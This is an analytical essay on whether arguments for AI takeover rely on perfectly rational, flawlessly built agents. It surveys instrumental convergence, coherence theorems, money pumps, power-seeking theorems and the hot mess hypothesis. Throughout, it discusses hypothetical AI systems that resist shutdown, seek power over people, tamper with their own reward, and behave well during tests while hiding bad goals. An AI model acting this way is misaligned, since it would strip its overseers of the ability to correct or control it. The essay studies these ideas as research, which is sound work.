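# Do arguments that AI will take over assume rational, flawlessly built systems?

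## The takeover argument and the assumptions critics find in it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Since the 2000s, a number of philosophers and computer scientists have argued that very capable AI might do this even without malice, because control is useful for reaching almost any goal. A common objection is that the argument assumes an AI that reasons like the ideal agent of an economics textbook and runs exactly as its makers designed it. Critics say nobody will ever build such a machine, because real software has bugs and real minds want inconsistent things. Proponents answer that their argument requires much less than perfection, and that bugs and badly chosen goals are part of what worries them.

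"Perfection" covers several assumptions, though both sides often treat it as one. These assumptions enter the argument at different points, so it helps to write the argument out first.

### The classic argument

Two works supply most of it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies unless their makers took care to counteract them. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, built a fuller case in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). With the steps that each author partly takes for granted filled in, the argument runs like this:

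1. People build an AI system far more capable than any human across most fields.
2. The system has goals: it acts, persistently, to bring about some outcomes and not others.
3. Those goals are not quite the ones people would want it to have.
4. Power (resources, influence, freedom from interference) helps with almost any goal.
5. So the system seeks power, at human expense where humans are in the way.
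6. Being so capable, it succeeds, and people cannot take control back.

The orthogonality thesis supports premise 3, but only in part. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, says that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and does not include wisdom or kindness. On this view, a system could be brilliant and aim only to count the grains of sand on a beach, though some critics doubt that anything brilliant would keep so foolish a goal. The thesis, if true, means that we cannot infer that a system is well-meaning from its being very intelligent. But it concerns only what is possible, and Bostrom adds in a note that it does not imply that it is easy to give a system whatever goal one likes.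 The rest of the support for premise 3 has to come from evidence that getting the right goal into a machine is hard.

Premise 4 is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. Omohundro's standard example, which he gave in a talk transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if someone switches it off, so any action that lets this happen scores very badly against its goal. More computing hardware and energy would help it play better. The robot would therefore have reasons to survive and acquire hardware even though nobody gave it those goals. The means Bostrom lists are self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, better technology and more resources. He dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" for them because it suggests an inner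 urge, whereas people can have good instrumental reasons to do something, such as filing their tax returns, without having a drive to do it.

Bostrom also attaches conditions that popular versions tend to drop. An agent that faces rivals of similar power, or lacks the technology to use raw matter and energy, may not find it worthwhile to acquire more. His case for unlimited acquisition concerns an agent with no serious rivals. That is why the book's central chapter, as the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) reconstructs it, starts from the claim that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over every other intelligence. The conclusion in that reconstruction is only that such a system *could* have the power and the reason to do things that lead to human extinction. The philosopher Gregor Betz (2017) words the conclusion more strongly, as a plausible default outcome,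 in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's argument.

The step from premise 4 to premise 5 is probably the weakest in the list. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an agent may not pursue power even if power would help it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An agent that does pursue power may also want only a little of it. To conclude that AI will take over, proponents have to show that many intelligent agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

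This makes premise 3 more demanding than it looks. As Thorstad notes, a system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would have goals that are "not quite ours", but this would be no cause for worry. The system's goals must give human control so little weight that it would trade that control away. Thorstad's objection rightly puts the burden of proof on those who make the takeover argument, but it doesn't show that AI systems will have the scruples that keep him from robbing a bank.

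### Where the disputed assumptions enter

The argument assumes rational, stable goal pursuit in premise 2 and relies on it in the step from 4 to 5. A system whose aims changed from one day to the next would gain little by hoarding resources for next year. Omohundro used a strong version of the assumption. His model is the expected-utility maximiser, an agent that ranks outcomes on one fixed scale and always picks the action with the highest probability-weighted value, and he held that self-improving systems would move towards that ideal. Bostrom assumes less, allowing in his 2012 paper that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational in every domain. Thorstad observes that many arguments for power-seeking still model AI systems as having and optimising goals in something like the expected-utility sense, which may not be obvious.

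The argument assumes competence across many fields in premise 1 and again in premise 6. Omohundro's chess robot is a slightly misleading example, because an ordinary chess program chooses among legal moves, and guarding its own power cable is not a legal move. To resist being switched off, the robot must know about cables and people and be able to act on that knowledge. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a post on a blog at Utrecht University, reads Omohundro as making a claim about AI "of the kind we already have". The narrowness of chess programs is a fair reply to that claim, but a much weaker reply to the claim about systems that are already "sufficiently powerful", the condition Omohundro sets in his talk. That condition makes broad competence a large assumption in its own right. Betz's map includes it as a separate premise, that the superintelligence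 has both the cognitive and the physical means to bring any resource on Earth under its control.

That leaves the assumption of an implementation that works as designed. It is harder to place, because the phrase has more than one meaning.

### Three kinds of flaw

A *capability flaw* is a defect that makes a system worse at reaching whatever it aims at. For example, a car's satellite navigation with a two-year-old map may send the driver to a bridge that has since closed.

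Now suppose the map is perfect, but the makers set the device only to minimise travel time, and it directs a stream of commuters down a lane past a primary school. The calculation is correct, but the system has a *goal flaw*, which means it aims at something its makers did not intend. They wanted quick routes that a sensible driver would also accept.

Or a delivery firm mounts the same device in a lorry, but nobody enters the lorry's height, so the lorry hits a low bridge. This kind of mistake is a *set-up flaw*, a flaw in the system's surroundings. For an AI model, these include its permissions, its network access and the instructions people give it.

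The classic argument assumes few serious capability flaws, since a system with many of them would not be far more capable than humans and would not win. But the argument requires a goal flaw, because premise 5 would not apply to a superhuman system that aimed at exactly what people want. None of the six premises involves set-up flaws, although careless administrators would presumably make a takeover easier. So "it would have bugs" can be an objection to the argument or a restatement of one of its premises, depending on which bugs the speaker means.

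Not every flaw in an AI's goals is dangerous. Omohundro imagines a chess robot with an internal counter of games won. If its makers told it to make the counter as large as possible, it could raise the number directly and stop playing. Such a robot would be useless for chess, but at first glance it seems less worrying than one whose goal is to win.

Bostrom distinguishes errors of judgement from bad goals in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book. He imagines years of accidents with driverless trucks and military drones. Investigators trace them to errors of judgement, engineers build smarter systems, the accidents become rarer, and everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer AI. That conclusion is correct for capability flaws. He then imagines a system whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do so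 only by giving helpful answers and earning money. Once it is clever enough, it can do so better by putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. The goal stays the same throughout, but greater capability turns a harmless flaw into a terrible one. This thought experiment is not evidence about actual machines, and it assumes that the goal stays fixed and crudely literal while everything else about the system improves.

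The makers would naturally be expected to test such a system before releasing it, but Bostrom argues that a system with bad goals and enough understanding of its situation would behave well during the tests. He may be right, but Philosophical Disquisitions points out that this seems to imply that no amount of good behaviour could ever rule out the danger, and that we might as well suspect the systems that already exist. If behaviour can't show whether a system is safe, one would like to look inside it and read its goals directly.

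With hand-written software this is often possible. A programmer who learns that the navigation device minimises minutes can find the line that sets the objective and change it. A neural network, the kind of system behind today's chatbots and AI agents, has no such line. It consists of a very large collection of numbers, which a training procedure repeatedly adjusts to improve the network's score on some measure. People write the procedure and choose the measure, but any resulting goals are somewhere in the numbers, which researchers can so far only partly interpret. The training code can therefore run without a single error and still produce a system that has the wrong goal.

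The difference also helps the critics. Thorstad grants that disastrous goals are easy to imagine if someone has to hard-code a bare instruction such as "cure cancer as fast as possible". But he sees no reason to assume that a system that broadly understands human morality and instructions would need to be given its goals so crudely.

### A statement of the argument from 2025

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the issue for two decades, restated the case in *The Problem* in 2025. The restatement keeps the outline of the six premises but changes much of the support for them.

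MIRI argue that the system will have goals without appealing to expected utility. They define goal-oriented behaviour as persistently changing the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome, and they add that this takes no human-like desires. Their example is Stockfish, a leading chess program, which works out a new route to the win whatever its opponent does. They argue that long and difficult tasks in a surprising world require both skill at getting round obstacles and a disposition to keep going, and that AI companies are deliberately trying to produce both. They base their claim that the goals will be wrong on how neural networks are made. They describe AI systems as "grown" and say that training tends to leave behind rough stand-ins for the intended goal. They compare these to the human taste for sugar, which was a guide to good nutrition until people invented junk food.

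This argument mostly doesn't assume an ideally rational agent, since it doesn't require perfectly consistent preferences. It assumes nearly the opposite of perfect implementation, because a central premise is that developers fail to get the intended goal into the machine. But it does assume a very capable system, one that surpasses people in economic, scientific and military ability. MIRI describe, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than humans.

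MIRI's argument also keeps the assumption of a stable goal. MIRI expects a system that will "stubbornly reorient" towards its targets whatever happens, and illustrates this with Stockfish, a program that only plays chess and whose developers set its goal in advance. Stockfish does show that a system can pursue a goal relentlessly without an inner life, but it is much less clear that we can infer from it how a system would behave if training had left it with a jumble of half-formed goals. Such a system might or might not pursue one of them relentlessly. MIRI expects that it would, mainly because it would otherwise fail at long tasks.

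### Harm, catastrophe and takeover

MIRI expect human extinction if governments do not intervene, and their research leadership put the probability above 90%. In the same document, they discuss "limited AI mishaps", such as a widespread slowdown of the internet caused by AI systems getting stuck in loops with one another. These outcomes are far apart in severity, and people who argue about flawed AI easily shift from discussing one to discussing the other.

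*Harm* is damage of any size, from a wrecked database to a death. A *catastrophe* is harm on an enormous scale, such as millions of deaths or the collapse of a country's basic services. *Takeover* concerns who is in control afterwards, whatever the death toll. A faulty system running a continent's electricity might kill a great many people and leave the survivors as much in control of their future as before. AI systems could also, in principle, gain lasting control with few deaths. Bostrom's term "existential risk" can apply with or without a takeover, because his definition covers both extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, and an accident could in principle cause either.

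The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, which Thorstad targets, separates these outcomes more carefully than the classic one. Carlsmith holds that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, that there will be strong incentives to do so, and that agents with the right goals will be much harder to build than ones that merely look attractive to deploy. He then holds that some misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways, that the problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power, and that this loss will be an existential catastrophe. Someone could accept that misaligned agents will seek power, and even do great damage in the attempt, but deny that humanity as a whole would lose power.

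## Whether the argument needs a perfectly rational agent

Much of the criticism about rationality targets Omohundro's strong version of premise 2, in which self-improving systems become expected-utility maximisers. The critics have largely won that exchange. How much this weakens the takeover argument depends on whether an agent has to be that rational to seek power, and it probably doesn't.

### Money pumps

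Omohundro's reason was that inconsistent choices waste resources. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and will pay one coin to swap what it holds for something it prefers. If it starts with A, it will pay a coin for B, another for C and a third to get A back. It is then three coins poorer, and because its preferences haven't changed, it will go round again. Philosophers call this a money pump. The same waste can happen without a swindler. A delivery robot that kept driving between three depots, because each looked better than the last, would drain its battery.

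Money, energy and time help with almost any goal, and a system with circular preferences can waste them. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it can keep paying to switch and end up where it started. A system that could inspect and rewrite itself would therefore have a reason to find and remove such loops, and Omohundro expected the result to be an expected-utility maximiser.

That last step relies on a theorem. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that one can describe an agent as maximising expected utility if, and only if, its preferences between gambles obey four axioms:

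- *Completeness*: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z. The agent with the coins breaks this one.
- *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the other 70% brings the same thing either way (and likewise for any other percentage).
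- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up a certain Y for a gamble between X and Z when the risk of Z is small enough, and will refuse when the risk is large enough.

The "utility" in the theorem is just a set of numbers that reproduces the agent's choices. The agent doesn't have to store the numbers or calculate with them.

The full argument is that an agent that breaks any of the axioms is open to sure losses, that a sufficiently advanced AI will not be, and that it will therefore behave like an expected-utility maximiser. Later writers, most prominently Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, developed this argument and spoke of "coherence theorems". Critics have attacked both premises and how proponents use the conclusion.

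### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, challenged the argument's conclusion in 2018. He argued that even if an advanced AI maximises expected utility, we can't infer anything from that about what it will do, because every possible pattern of behaviour maximises some utility function.

Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* an action. Define *U*(*h*, *a*) as 1 if the agent does *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise. The agent scores 1 at every step, and anything that behaved differently would score less. A robot that lies on the floor and twitches perfectly maximises its own *U*, and so does a machine that always takes the option labelled "A". Neither would hoard resources or resist being switched off.

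The agent with the coins can be defended in the same way. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then home again. The airline hasn't pumped her for money, because she wanted to visit Paris and come back. Perhaps the agent likewise enjoys going from A to B to C and back to A. The axioms restrict how preferences fit together, but not what they can be about.

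Shah also points out that in a world without chance, most of the rationality axioms are irrelevant, and the only remaining requirement is that the agent's preferences don't run in circles. It would be very strange if we could deduce from this alone that a machine will take over the world. Shah does expect people to build goal-directed AI, but because of what people want and how they train machines, not because of any theorem about rationality.

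The obvious repair is to let utility depend only on outcomes, meaning what the world is like at some later time, and not on the whole history of who did what. A preference for going round in circles then no longer justifies doing so, and twitching is a poor way to bring about most outcomes. Defenders expect AIs to care about outcomes in this sense because of how they are trained. Developers grade systems by results, so a strategy that wastes effort going in circles scores worse than one that doesn't, and training will tend to remove it, along with any unusual preference for circles. This seems right for systems that developers train on results, but defenders who rely on it are conceding a point to Shah, since they add exactly the kind of premise about training that he said was missing. The question also becomes empirical, because the answer depends on how thoroughly training removes waste.

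### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), disputes the premise that breaking the axioms leads to sure losses. He checked the theorems that writers on AI risk cite for this premise and found that none of them states it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention losses. The "Dutch book" results concern bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns agents whose policy no other policy beats in every respect, but it assumes that their preferences are complete and transitive.

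That leaves money pumps, which aren't theorems, because each one assumes something about how the agent would choose when offered the trades. Thornley concentrates on the pump for completeness. The most careful set of money pumps, in a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, assumes completeness in its arguments for the other three axioms, so a successful objection to the completeness pump also weakens those arguments.

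An agent can be forced to choose between two options without having complete preferences. Thornley distinguishes two ways of having no preference, which you can tell apart by adding a small bonus to one option. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take either, but if you add a dollar to one pot, they will take that one. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and may still have none if you add a dollar to the egg. This second case is called a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

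You might pump an agent with such a gap in two trades. It starts with the egg and a dollar. You offer the album for both, and since it doesn't prefer what it has, it may accept. Then you offer the egg, without the dollar, for the album, and it may accept again for the same reason. It is now a dollar worse off by its own standards. This can happen even if it knew from the start what you would offer.

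But the agent doesn't have to make both trades. Thornley proposes that it never choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, it will not accept the egg alone, so it keeps the album and has lost nothing. He also shows that this policy never makes the agent act against its own preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and that it can foresee the trades and its own later choices. Suppose the policy rules out the album because it is worse than something the agent turned down, and the agent has to take a third option that is worse still. Then everything on offer at the second step was worse than what the agent turned down at the first, and an agent with foresight would not have gone on to the second step.

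The policy requires the agent to remember what it has refused. Gustafsson holds that the rationality of a choice depends only on what lies ahead, so the lost dollar can't count against taking the egg. Thornley replies that even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, the argument about AI depends on a prediction that advanced systems will ignore their past refusals, and these systems have an obvious motive not to. A simpler policy, from the researcher John Wentworth, is to trade only for things one strictly prefers. This defeats the pump above, but it makes the agent pass up some good deals. If the agent has the egg and you offer to swap it for the album, and then to swap the album for the egg plus a dollar, the agent will refuse the first trade and so miss out on the dollar.

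One commenter objected that hardly anyone had claimed every advanced AI must be a perfect expected-utility maximiser, and asked for a realistic example of a powerful, economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Thornley answered that he was disputing a weaker claim, that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will in at least one situation choose something worse by its own standards. He seems to be right that no theorem shows this. The request for a realistic example is also fair, though human beings are arguably one.

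None of this makes an agent with preferential gaps safe, because it matters where the gaps are. An agent might have no preference between the egg and the album and still prefer having more money and computing power to having less. Thornley has since proposed deliberately giving an AI no preference between shutting down sooner and shutting down later, so that it wouldn't give up anything to prevent an earlier shutdown. But somebody would have to build that gap in, since we can't count on it to arise by accident.

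### Whether consistency is worth its price

The more interesting part of Adam Bales's *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025) concerns the other premise, that advanced AI will not be open to sure losses. Bales, also a philosopher, disagrees with Thornley about completeness, since he accepts Gustafsson's pump for it, but he finds no pump for continuity. An agent that breaks continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some dreadful outcome, and the same to avoid a 0.1% risk or any smaller one. This is odd, but the agent gets something for its penny each time, so it doesn't suffer a sure loss.

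Bales then asks why anyone would remove every inconsistency from an AI, when successful institutions haven't removed all of their own. On a company board of three, Alice and Bob might prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol might prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice might prefer Z to X. Each of them can be consistent, yet the board, voting by majority, would have the same circular preferences as the agent with the coins. Companies face fierce competition, and many still decide by majority vote.

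Perfect consistency has modest benefits. A money pump works only if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and can supply the goods. People who take advantage of others usually do it by lying, by making threats or by knowing more about the stock market, and obeying the four axioms doesn't protect against any of these. Achieving perfect consistency would also take effort that engineers could spend on making the system better at something else. Calculating expected utility over a detailed description of the world takes an impossible amount of computation, and so does always behaving as if one had calculated it.

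Self-improvement raises another problem. An AI with circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) must drop one of them to design a consistent successor. If it drops its preference for C over A, the successor will prefer A to C and will spend resources to get from C to A. The original AI still prefers C, so it would see this as spending resources to make things worse. It therefore has a reason not to remove its own inconsistencies, contrary to Omohundro's assumption that a system would welcome their removal.

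Bales ends with the weaker claim that people's efforts to make AI capable will push it towards approximating an expected-utility maximiser, especially in situations that it meets often or where others might well exploit it. He accepts that we can predict little from this without knowing what sort of utility function the system has.

The example of the board suggests that AI systems as incoherent as large companies could still be formidable, a point Bales doesn't discuss. A company with circular preferences about some things can still pursue profit for decades, buy up its rivals and lobby governments. People's main protection from companies is that companies consist of people and have to deal with other organisations of similar strength, while companies' inconsistency adds very little.

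### A pressure of unknown strength

Grace wrote her essay in answer to Shah. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* had already accepted that Shah's logic is sound but objected that it misses a connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace tries to identify that connection.

She first argues that Shah is discussing what is logically possible, whereas the issue is what is likely. Even if any behaviour could in principle come from a coherent agent, behaviours needn't all be equally likely once something is pushing agents towards coherence.

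She also argues that coherence depends partly on the preferences a system actually has, not only on how its behaviour looks from outside. In her example, an assistant program manages somebody's gym membership. It signs the user up for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 plan that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for coming only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week instead of $5 and can't attend the morning classes. An observer could always invent a utility function that this sequence maximises. But suppose the program actually has separate preferences for the user having a membership, having a better one and keeping more money, and weighs them differently in each comparison. Then it is failing by the standards of its own preferences, so there is something to fix.

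According to Grace, the system might correct itself, its makers might correct it or select a better version, or it might lose out to competitors that waste less. A corrected system will usually resemble the old one with fewer internal conflicts. The gym program, for example, will probably settle on a steady price for morning classes and is very unlikely to come to prefer this exact sequence of purchases. The correction will tend to make the system more effective at pursuing goals, because a system that works for an outcome on Monday and against it on Tuesday has less effect on the world than one that works consistently in one direction.

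This is a good reply to anyone who uses Shah's construction to show that coherence is irrelevant to how AI will behave, but Grace is careful not to claim too much for it. Nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans have been under it for hundreds of thousands of years and still make choices in laboratory tests that no utility function fits. The argument also may not apply to a system that has only tendencies to act in certain ways and nothing that deserves the name "preferences".

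She later published a longer list of doubts about the case for AI risk, and several weaken her own argument. One is that a system can correct itself and end up no better. For example, a system might prefer apples to bananas, value bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below, so it decides to treat the two as equal. Its preferences are still circular, because it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas, oranges and pears equally, and prefers pears to apples. She guesses that such failures are rarer than successes, but says she doesn't know.

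Another doubt is about the word "goal-directed". She calls a system a pseudo-agent if it pushes towards some outcome without consistently maximising anything. A thermostat is a very weak example. One could also imagine a household robot that reliably tidies the house by following a huge number of if-then rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It would have no tendency to look for strange new ways of tidying or to make itself more consistent. Customers would buy it if it tidied well, and might prefer it if more single-minded machines kept doing unforeseen damage. In such a world, an AI might run a supermarket chain for profit, making plans and forecasting demand, without ever considering whether control of the government would help, because its makers didn't train it to behave that way.

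Grace's rule-following robot shows that useful work doesn't always need a maximiser. The example is less convincing for the long, unpredictable tasks that MIRI has in mind, because nobody can write the rules for those ahead of time, and a system that finds its own way round obstacles is already more than a list of reflexes. Researchers have begun to measure how consistently real models behave on such tasks.

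### Power-seeking without perfect rationality

So an advanced AI may well never be an expected-utility maximiser in the strict sense. We can judge how much this weakens the takeover argument by looking at the attempts to prove that agents tend to seek power.

The best known is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner, Shah and three others. It uses a simplified world made up of a list of states, where each action moves the agent to a new state with fixed probabilities and a reward function gives every state a score. An optimal agent acts to collect the highest total score. Roughly, the paper proves that if one choice leaves more final states within reach than another, then for most reward functions an optimal agent that cares enough about the distant future will take the choice that leaves more open. "Most" means that if any set of scores is shuffled among the states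 in every possible way, that choice is optimal for at least half of the resulting reward functions. Being switched off is typically a single state with no way out, so for most reward functions such an agent will stay on. Shah's twitching robot is still possible in this world, but its reward function is unusual.

A small example shows how the counting works. An agent stands in a room with an exit and a door. The exit leads to one outcome, and the door leads to a hall where the agent can choose any of three others. As far as we know, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one the agent wants most. If the agent is rational, it uses the exit only when it most wants the outcome there, which is one time in four. It takes the door the other three times, even though it has no built-in preference for doors.

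Now make it less rational. Suppose that 40% of the time a fault makes it toss a coin between the exit and the door, and that otherwise it chooses correctly. It takes the door with probability 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 50%, which is 65%. However bad the fault, the figure stays above 50% until the coin makes every decision. Other defects give other numbers:

| How the agent decides | Chance that it takes the door |
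|---|---|
| Goes for the outcome it ranks highest | 75% |
| The same, but tosses a coin at the start 40% of the time | 65% |
| Goes for the outcome it ranks lowest, because of a bug | 75% |
| Ignores its goal and picks one of the four outcomes at random | 75% |
| Ignores its goal and tosses a coin between exit and door | 50% |

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli generalised this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They replace the requirement that the agent be optimal with retargetability, the property that changing a system's goal changes which outcomes it brings about. In the example, if a goal leads the agent to use the exit, swapping the value it places on the exit's outcome with the value it places on any one of the three outcomes behind the door will make it take the door instead. There are three such swaps, so across all goals, those that lead the agent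 through the door outnumber those that lead it to the exit by at least three to one. The proof does not depend on how the agent reaches its decision. It covers agents that settle for a good enough outcome, agents that are only more likely to choose what they value more, and some agents that learn from experience.

So an agent doesn't have to be a flawless reasoner to tend towards power. But the table also raises a problem for proponents. The agent that picks its outcome at random takes the door exactly as often as the ideal one, and so does the one that gets everything backwards. The result counts options, and an agent doesn't need competence to end up on the side with most of them. Competence would matter if a guard stood in front of the door. A capable agent whose goal lay behind the door would look for another way in, while the random one would give up or go to the exit. In a takeover,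 people are guarding the door, and the theorem doesn't establish which agents would get past them. To show that some would, proponents need the premise that the system is very capable, and capability flaws count directly against that premise.

An agent also needs some competence to be retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli apply their result to agents that learn to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which even leaving the first room is hard. An agent that never learned to leave would stay there whatever reward its makers set, so nobody could retarget it to anything outside.

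The counting has other weak points. The number of outcomes on each side depends on how finely we divide them. If we counted leaving by the exit on the left foot and on the right foot as separate outcomes, the door's lead would shrink, though presumably few goals depend on that difference. "Power" in these papers means having many options, which is quite different from having power over people. The theorems also treat every shuffled version of a goal as equally relevant, but developers don't choose their reward functions by shuffling. Turner conceded this last point about the 2021 result but thought it mattered little, because the theorem still shows the direction of the pressure when nobody has taken care to counteract it. Someone who thinks training usually produces modest, human-like goals will give the theorem much less weight than someone who thinks it produces something close to a random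 draw.

### Ideal agents with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) used decision theory to test the assumption that if imperfect agents tend to seek power, ideal ones must do so even more strongly. He found the case weaker than Bostrom made it look.

Gallow grants almost everything that critics dispute. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, who is perfectly rational and whose desires are a random draw from all possible desires. Each complete way the world might be gets a number for how well it would satisfy her. He then asks whether, when she has *n* options, rationality alone gives any of them a better than 1/*n* chance of being chosen. This is a weak test, but most of the means on Bostrom's list still fail it. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or more resources.

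When Sia makes a single choice between two acts, each act has an even chance of being the better one by her desires, whatever the acts are. This is because any desires that make act A better than act B can be reversed, so that whatever she liked more than average she now likes less than average by the same amount. The reversed desires are just as probable, and they make B better.

When Sia has three or more acts to choose from, a bias appears towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose that A leads to one particular world for certain, while B and C each spread their chances evenly over thousands of worlds. The high and low values of those worlds nearly cancel out, so the expected values of B and C will be close to average whatever Sia's desires are. The value of A is above average half the time, and Sia then chooses A. The rest of the time, Sia is equally likely to choose B or C. Sia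 therefore chooses A about 50% of the time and B and C about 25% each, whereas without a bias each would be chosen a third of the time. This bias is an effect of rationality, but it is not a drive for power.

Gallow also finds that Sia is biased towards keeping her present desires, as Bostrom thought, and towards acts that give her more choices later on. The bias towards later choices explains the example of the exit and the door. Sia takes the door 75% of the time if she can choose between the three outcomes behind it, but only 50% of the time if a lottery chooses for her, because the symmetry argument then applies. So Gallow and Turner agree about the mathematics here, but Gallow doesn't think a bias towards having choices amounts to a bias towards power or resources. The two biases favour the same act in some decisions and not in others. Having more choices can also have drawbacks, since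 a bigger menu takes longer to read and having more options than one's neighbours may cause resentment.

Like Thorstad, Gallow complains that people infer that something would be rational to pursue just because it would be useful to have, and he stresses that pursuing it has costs. For example, an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to develop new technology first. Some people answer that gaining power would take a superintelligence much less effort than it takes us. Gallow replies that a cost is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs are low is already assuming something about the agent's desires.

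That reply works for Sia, but it seems less convincing for an AI with ordinary aims. If the aim is to win chess games or raise a company's profits, getting more computers mostly takes time and money, and a more capable system would need less of both. The difference arises because Gallow gives each world its number independently, so how much Sia likes one world tells us nothing about how much she likes another that differs by a single grain of sand. Such desires closely resemble Shah's made-up utility functions, and more steel or electricity is of no general use in satisfying them. With real goals, many worlds score alike. A system that wants to win at chess will give two worlds the same score if it wins the same games in both, and resources help it in a great many worlds at once. Gallow has shown that Bostrom's conclusion doesn't follow from rationality alone when we know nothing about an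 agent's goals. This leaves open whether it follows from rationality plus the sort of goals that training produces, and he says himself that the dangers call for empirical work.

Other philosophers dispute different parts of the thesis. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, such as raising the probability that it comes about, and that the available accounts are inadequate. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject even the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow kept, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. In their view, an agent is irrational in the relevant way only if it neglects the means to a goal it has, and an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it. They may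 be right about what counts as irrational, but their argument is less reassuring about behaviour, because a system that chooses actions by forecasting how well they serve its current goal would still tend to avoid a change of goal that it predicts would serve the current one badly.

How random a real system's goals are depends on how developers make it. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argues that language models get vaguely human-like goals from imitating human text, so a random draw is a poor model of those goals, and that these systems don't look like maximisers. It adds that developers train newer reasoning models further by rewarding correct answers, however the models reach them, and that this may make the models less human-like and closer to the relentless optimisers of the classic argument.

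## Whether more capable AI acts more or less consistently

If the pressure towards coherence that Grace described is strong, more capable models should already act more consistently than less capable ones. Researchers have begun to test this and disagree about the answer, partly because "coherence" can mean that a system has one simple goal, that it repeats its mistakes, that its preferences fit into a ranking, or just that it doesn't contradict itself.

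### The hot mess hypothesis

In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher now at the AI company Anthropic, argued that the fear of AI takeover relies on an unstated assumption that a superintelligent machine will be "supercoherent", meaning that it will pursue one well-defined goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. He saw little reason to expect this, since humans are apparently the most intelligent creatures on the planet and they constantly sabotage their own plans. When a language model misbehaves, he argued, it usually does something ill-conceived that it might not have done with a slightly different prompt or random seed, and it is hardly ever pursuing some other definite goal. He therefore proposed that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, and called this the hot mess theory.

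Sohl-Dickstein's evidence was a small survey. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a later paper he co-wrote, describes its design. Four people drew up lists of machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five people then ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein told none of them his hypothesis. Within each group (living creatures, AI models and organisations), the entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

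Eleven rankings by people he knew are weak evidence, and he called the survey a pilot. The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, perhaps because the question asked about several things at once, including how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A thermostat's behaviour is easy to explain, but it will heat a room all night with the window open. A woman with a job, three children and an interest in beetles is much harder to sum up in one goal, though she may be pursuing all of her goals competently. The raters were probably ranking entities partly by how simple they are.

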